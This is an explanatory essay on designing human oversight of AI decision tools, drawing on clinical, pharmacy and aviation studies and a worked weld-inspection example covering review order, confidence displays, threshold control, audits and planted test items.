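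The AI also needs to reach its judgement without seeing the person's. Physicians who answered before consulting the model then pasted their answers into it along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. A plant can avoid this problem by running the AI before the inspector starts and hiding the result until the inspector has saved a verdict.

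Other experiments have produced conflicting results about which order makes people more accurate. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. Yin and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own first judgement. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite for veterinary radiologists, who rarely changed a judgement once they had made it.

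A second person can settle disagreements between a person and an AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's result decides. The researchers applied this rule to more than 41,000 existing decisions, including diagnoses of skin lesions, and calculated that it would have been about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

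The method worked mainly because people are slow to give up a first judgement. When the AI was right and contradicted their first judgement, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas a second person agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, the method did worse than ordinary advice, because the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

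In those datasets, a second person would have been needed in 22% to 49% of cases. Disagreements would be much rarer in weld inspection because most welds are sound. The table uses the error rates from the weld example and assumes all errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Flaws missed, of 100 | Sound welds rejected | Readings by inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 10 | 99 | 10,000 |
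| Inspector and AI, either can reject | 0.5 | 295 | 10,000 |
| Inspector and AI, second inspector settles disagreements | 1.9 | 5 | 10,307 |

Adding the second inspector would save 290 sound welds from rejection and let through 1.4 more flaws. This is worthwhile unless missing a flaw is more than about 200 times as bad as rejecting a sound weld. Real results would probably be worse, since disagreements tend to involve the hardest echoes, which the second inspector may also misread.

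### Checks that follow the person's decision

The largest tests of this sequence in routine work come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its AI Consult software uses a language model to check what clinicians enter in a patient's record. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the model reviews the record so far and returns green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern or red for serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can leave the decision unchanged.

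A check works best after someone has recorded a judgement but before anyone has acted on it. The laboratory experiments don't capture this effect of timing. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to reverse.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, which Penda had in effect assigned at random, across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of the records. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Clinicians with AI Consult also wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. OpenAI, whose model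 the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed more than 9,000 patients of 103 clinicians for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records more highly. The tool therefore seems to improve what clinicians write down, and any effect on patients' short-term recovery is probably modest.

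Clinicians in the trial relied on their own judgment, perhaps too much. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

The AI can check only what the clinician has entered. Korom and colleagues describe safety reports in which the tool couldn't have helped because the necessary detail was missing from the record. An AI that reads the inspector's report would have the same weakness, but one that reads the raw scan could find an echo the inspector didn't mention.

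Pharmacists do a similar check when they compare the pills in a filled bottle with a reference image. Kim and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 pharmacists, and in one part of it the AI responded only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. In the trials they analysed, the AI challenged 1,031 decisions, and 837 of those challenges (81%) were wrong. The researchers had chosen images that lowered the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79%, so that participants would see enough errors. If the AI had its normal accuracy, the pharmacists were still wrong about 5% of the time, and the two made errors independently, about 22% of challenges would be wrong.

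Pharmacists' trust ratings changed by about 16 points out of 100 after a challenge, compared with about 6 when the AI's result was on screen from the start. This comparison is biased against challenges, because most of them were wrong, while most of the results shown from the start were right. Kim and colleagues reported trust but not accuracy, so the experiment can't show which order helps pharmacists catch more wrong pills.

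In an operating theatre, the check for medication errors has to come between preparing a drug and giving it. *Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* describes a wearable device that costs about $100, designed for Ugandan hospitals that can't afford barcode systems.

### Values, marks and confidence

The crack detector could display a length, a box around a suspicious echo or a confidence score. If it displays a length, such as 2.7 mm, the inspector can measure the crack again, and the verdict still depends on the decision rule. A box only shows where to look, and it can make the rest of the scan seem safe. If a score is calibrated, the inspector can use it to judge how carefully to check. The length seems the best default, shown with its uncertainty because a number alone can look more exact than it is.

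Most of the experimental evidence is about showing users how confident the AI is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice. Half of the pilots saw continual updates of the aid's confidence, while the rest knew only how reliable it was overall. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

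A pilot who chooses the wrong response can feel the aircraft react badly, but an inspector who misjudges a weld gets no such feedback. Checking pills is more like inspecting welds. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists check 100 bottles with AI and 100 without. For half of them, the AI also displayed how certain it was. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

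| | No AI | AI without confidence | AI with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI right | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI wrong | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI right | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI wrong | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues concluded that displaying the AI's confidence protected pharmacists when the AI approved the wrong pills. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so each group of 15 made 30 of these decisions. Pharmacists who saw the AI's confidence got 25 right (83.3%), compared with 23 (76.7%) for those who didn't.

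The clearer effect is that pharmacists who saw the AI's confidence rejected more bottles, whether the pills were right or wrong. They caught about 95% of all the wrong pills, compared with 91% in the other AI group, but also rejected 7.6% of the right ones, compared with 4.6%. That looks more like a lower threshold for rejecting bottles than a better ability to tell good advice from bad. It may still be worthwhile, because a wrong rejection leads to a second look, while a wrong approval can poison a patient.

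*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment that varied the form of AI advice. The form changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from flawed advice. Explanations may not help either. Berger and colleagues analysed data on expert dermatologists and found that adding an explanation to the AI's advice did not improve on the advice alone. Designers can use the display to make people more or less cautious, but they shouldn't count on it to help people spot the AI's mistakes.

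Penda added a green checkmark to show that nothing was wrong, because clinicians were waiting in case an alert was still on its way. The mark ended the waiting, but it also looks like approval. With a plain "check complete" message, clinicians would still know they could carry on, and they might be less reassured.

### Who controls the threshold

In the weld example, raising the threshold back to its original level avoids 792 false alarms per lot but lets four more flaws through. A production manager sees the drop in false alarms the same day, while a leak from a missed flaw may take years to appear. The threshold should therefore be set by someone whose targets don't depend on output or on sales of the tool, such as the plant's head of quality or safety.

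The person responsible for the alarm threshold needs the supplier's error rates at each setting and a log of every change. A sensible rule would let anyone on the inspection team lower the threshold immediately, but require written approval to raise it, with an estimate of how many more defects would be missed. The main drawback is delay. If a new batch of pipes sets off hundreds of false alarms, inspectors will have to deal with them until the approval comes.

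At Penda, the clinical quality team decided what should trigger a red alert. It insisted on one when vital signs were missing, but relaxed the standard for medical histories because taking full histories would have required too large a change in how the clinics worked. A distant supplier could hardly have made that judgement. But the team also wanted clinicians to adopt the tool, so it had a reason to keep the number of alerts low. Korom and colleagues didn't compare the team's thresholds with anyone else's, so the case for independent control of thresholds rests more on incentives than on experiments.

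Penda set these thresholds by describing examples of each colour in the model's written instructions. This way, Penda can easily switch models, but a new model might interpret the same words differently. The person in charge of the thresholds should therefore approve changes of model as well as changes of wording.

### Auditing the unflagged items

In an audit, people examine a random sample of what the tool left unflagged. This directly addresses verification bias, which hides a tool's misses when only flagged items get a second look. If a share p of the unflagged items is defective, the chance that n random ones include no defect is

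(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of unflagged welds were flawed, the chance of finding no flaws in a random sample of 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Inspectors who find no flaws in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged welds are flawed. In general, when a random sample of n welds contains no flaws, the 95% upper limit on the flaw rate is about 3/n.

That limit of 0.1% would still allow almost 10 flaws among the 9,707 unflagged welds in the example. Since the AI finds 95 flaws, its sensitivity could be as low as 91%.

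The plant should decide in advance how many flaws found in an audit call for action. Demanding a perfect audit would also be a mistake, because the detector is expected to miss 5 flaws and a sample of 3,000 would include at least one of them 84% of the time. If the plant acts on four or more, a detector that still finds 95% of flaws would trigger a false alert about 3% of the time. The audit would catch a drop in sensitivity to 80% about 91% of the time, whereas counting the AI's flags would probably not reveal it.

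These figures assume that the auditors find every flaw in the sample. To help them do so, the plant should mix the audited scans with flagged ones and hide the AI's marks, so that the auditors don't know which scans the AI has passed.

The physicians' ratings of AI Consult show what an audit can find. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error, grouped by the final colour for that part of the visit.

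| | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |
| Tests ordered | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |

For diagnosis and treatment, the colours were informative, although green did not reliably mean there was no error. For the tests clinicians ordered, the colours were almost unrelated to the errors the physicians found. Someone who reviewed only red alerts would have found errors in 29% of them and might have thought the tool was working. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

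**Planted test items.** Dangerous items can be too rare for random audits to find many. *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system* (Tabuchi, Ishitobi and colleagues, 2024) reports five medical errors in 18,762 operations after a Japanese eye hospital added an AI check of the patient's identity, the side of the operation and the replacement lens to its surgical checklist. With so few errors, managers can't learn from ordinary work whether staff still respond properly to a warning.

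Airport security software tests screeners by inserting images of fake weapons and explosives into X-ray images of real bags. It records whether the screener reports them, then reveals that they were fake. A weld plant could similarly insert recorded flaws into its scans. It would learn more about its inspectors from forty inserted flaws in a week than from the handful of real misses in a batch of welds.

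The plant can also test people and the AI separately. To find out whether inspectors rely too much on flags, it can insert a known flaw and hide the AI's flag, or put a false flag on a sound weld. Neither test endangers anyone, as long as the software removes the inserted flaws and false flags before a crew acts on them.

Planted items have to look real, or inspectors will learn to recognise them. They also make flaws more common than usual, which may keep inspectors more alert and make the results too favourable. Planted items can't reveal a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant, so random audits are still necessary to find those.

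### Measuring the tool's influence

When the AI reports a number, the plant can calculate how far it moves people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a person makes a first judgement, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final judgement. The weight of advice is

(final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose an inspector estimates a flaw at 1.6 mm, sees an AI reading of 2.2 mm and settles on 2.0 mm. The inspector moved 0.4 mm across a gap of 0.6 mm, so the weight given to the AI's reading is 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. A weight of 0 means the reading had no effect, and 1 means the inspector adopted it completely. If the plant uses a guard band and accepts readings only up to 1.8 mm, this shift changes the verdict from pass to fail.

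The measure is unreliable when the inspector's first reading is close to the AI's. If the inspector first reads 2.1 mm and changes it to 2.3 mm after measuring again, an AI reading of 2.2 mm gives a weight of 2, which makes no sense as a measure of influence. Researchers therefore often leave out cases where the gap is small. The average weight also depends on how it is calculated. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives average weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A calculation that counted larger gaps more heavily gave 0.55 for both.

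**When a high weight is right.** If two readings are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the AI's reading a weight of

(person's uncertainty)² / [(person's uncertainty)² + (AI's uncertainty)²]

If the standard uncertainty is 0.2 mm for the inspector and 0.1 mm for the AI, the best weight for the AI's measurement is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. The inspector who gave it a weight of 0.67 relied on the AI slightly too little. Keeping the weight low to preserve independence would make the final measurement less accurate.

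In the yes-or-no decisions in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. But giving the AI's reading a high weight in the final figure also passes on its systematic errors. If the AI reads one kind of crack 0.5 mm too short, a weight of 0.8 makes the final figure 0.4 mm too short.

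The plant therefore needs to know whether people follow the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The plant can measure both with planted items, because it knows their true answers. An inspector who gives the AI's readings a weight of 0.8 whether they are correct or wrong is adding little judgement about when to trust it.

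For yes-or-no verdicts, the plant can count how often people switch to the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that this works only when a person's first judgement differs from the AI's.

**Withholding results at random.** Inspectors may search less carefully because they know the AI's answer is coming, and their first judgements alone can't show whether they do. The plant can test for this by withholding the AI's result from a random selection of inspectors or scans and comparing the outcomes.

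For comparison, Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so displaying the alerts was making little difference. Penda then fixed technical problems, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the group that saw alerts and stayed at 40% in the other. This showed that the alerts had gained influence, and separate ratings by physicians suggested that the influence was mostly good. Penda needed those ratings because ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts can also push them to agree with wrong alerts.

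In the weld example, inspectors working alone would reject 30% of flagged welds. If displaying the flags raised this to 90%, hiding the flags on a tenth of those welds would reveal the effect within a single lot. Inspectors would reject about 9 of the 29 welds with hidden flags, compared with 26 if the flags were shown. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% with 80% probability would take about seven lots. The screen must show that the result is hidden, because inspectors would otherwise take a missing flag as a sign that the weld is sound.

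Withholding a result can lead to deaths if nobody sees it in time. Among Penda's clinicians without access, three safety reports involved hidden red alerts that might have prevented the problem if someone had seen and followed them. One of these reports concerned a young adult with chest pain who died. A plant can avoid this risk by revealing the hidden flag after the inspector saves a verdict and before anyone accepts the weld.

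### The time these steps take

Plants buy inspection AI largely to save labour, so managers may object that the safeguards use up the savings. Some safeguards do take time. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the median time with a clinician was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. In the later trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Physicians in the experiment by Everett and colleagues took about a minute longer per case when they answered before seeing the AI's output, but that difference could be due to chance.

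At the weld plant, auditing 3,000 scans in every lot would cancel nearly a third of the reading that triage saves. The plant could instead audit 300 scans in each of ten lots. With 293 flagged scans and 40 planted flaws, inspectors would then read 633 scans per lot, 94% fewer than the 10,000 they read before triage. However, the plant would take longer to discover a sudden fall in the AI's sensitivity. A larger audit makes sense when the tool is new, or after a change to the probe, the alloy or the model.

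Recording a judgement first, however, requires the inspector to read the scan. If the plant requires this for every scan, the objection is correct and the tool saves no reading time. A quicker option is to have the inspector measure the echo before seeing the AI's length, but only on flagged scans. If that adds a minute per flagged scan, it takes about five hours per lot. This keeps the inspector's measurement independent, but doesn't help find flaws the AI didn't flag. If a plant needs a person to search every weld for those flaws, it can still use the AI to find more flaws, but it loses most of the labour saving.
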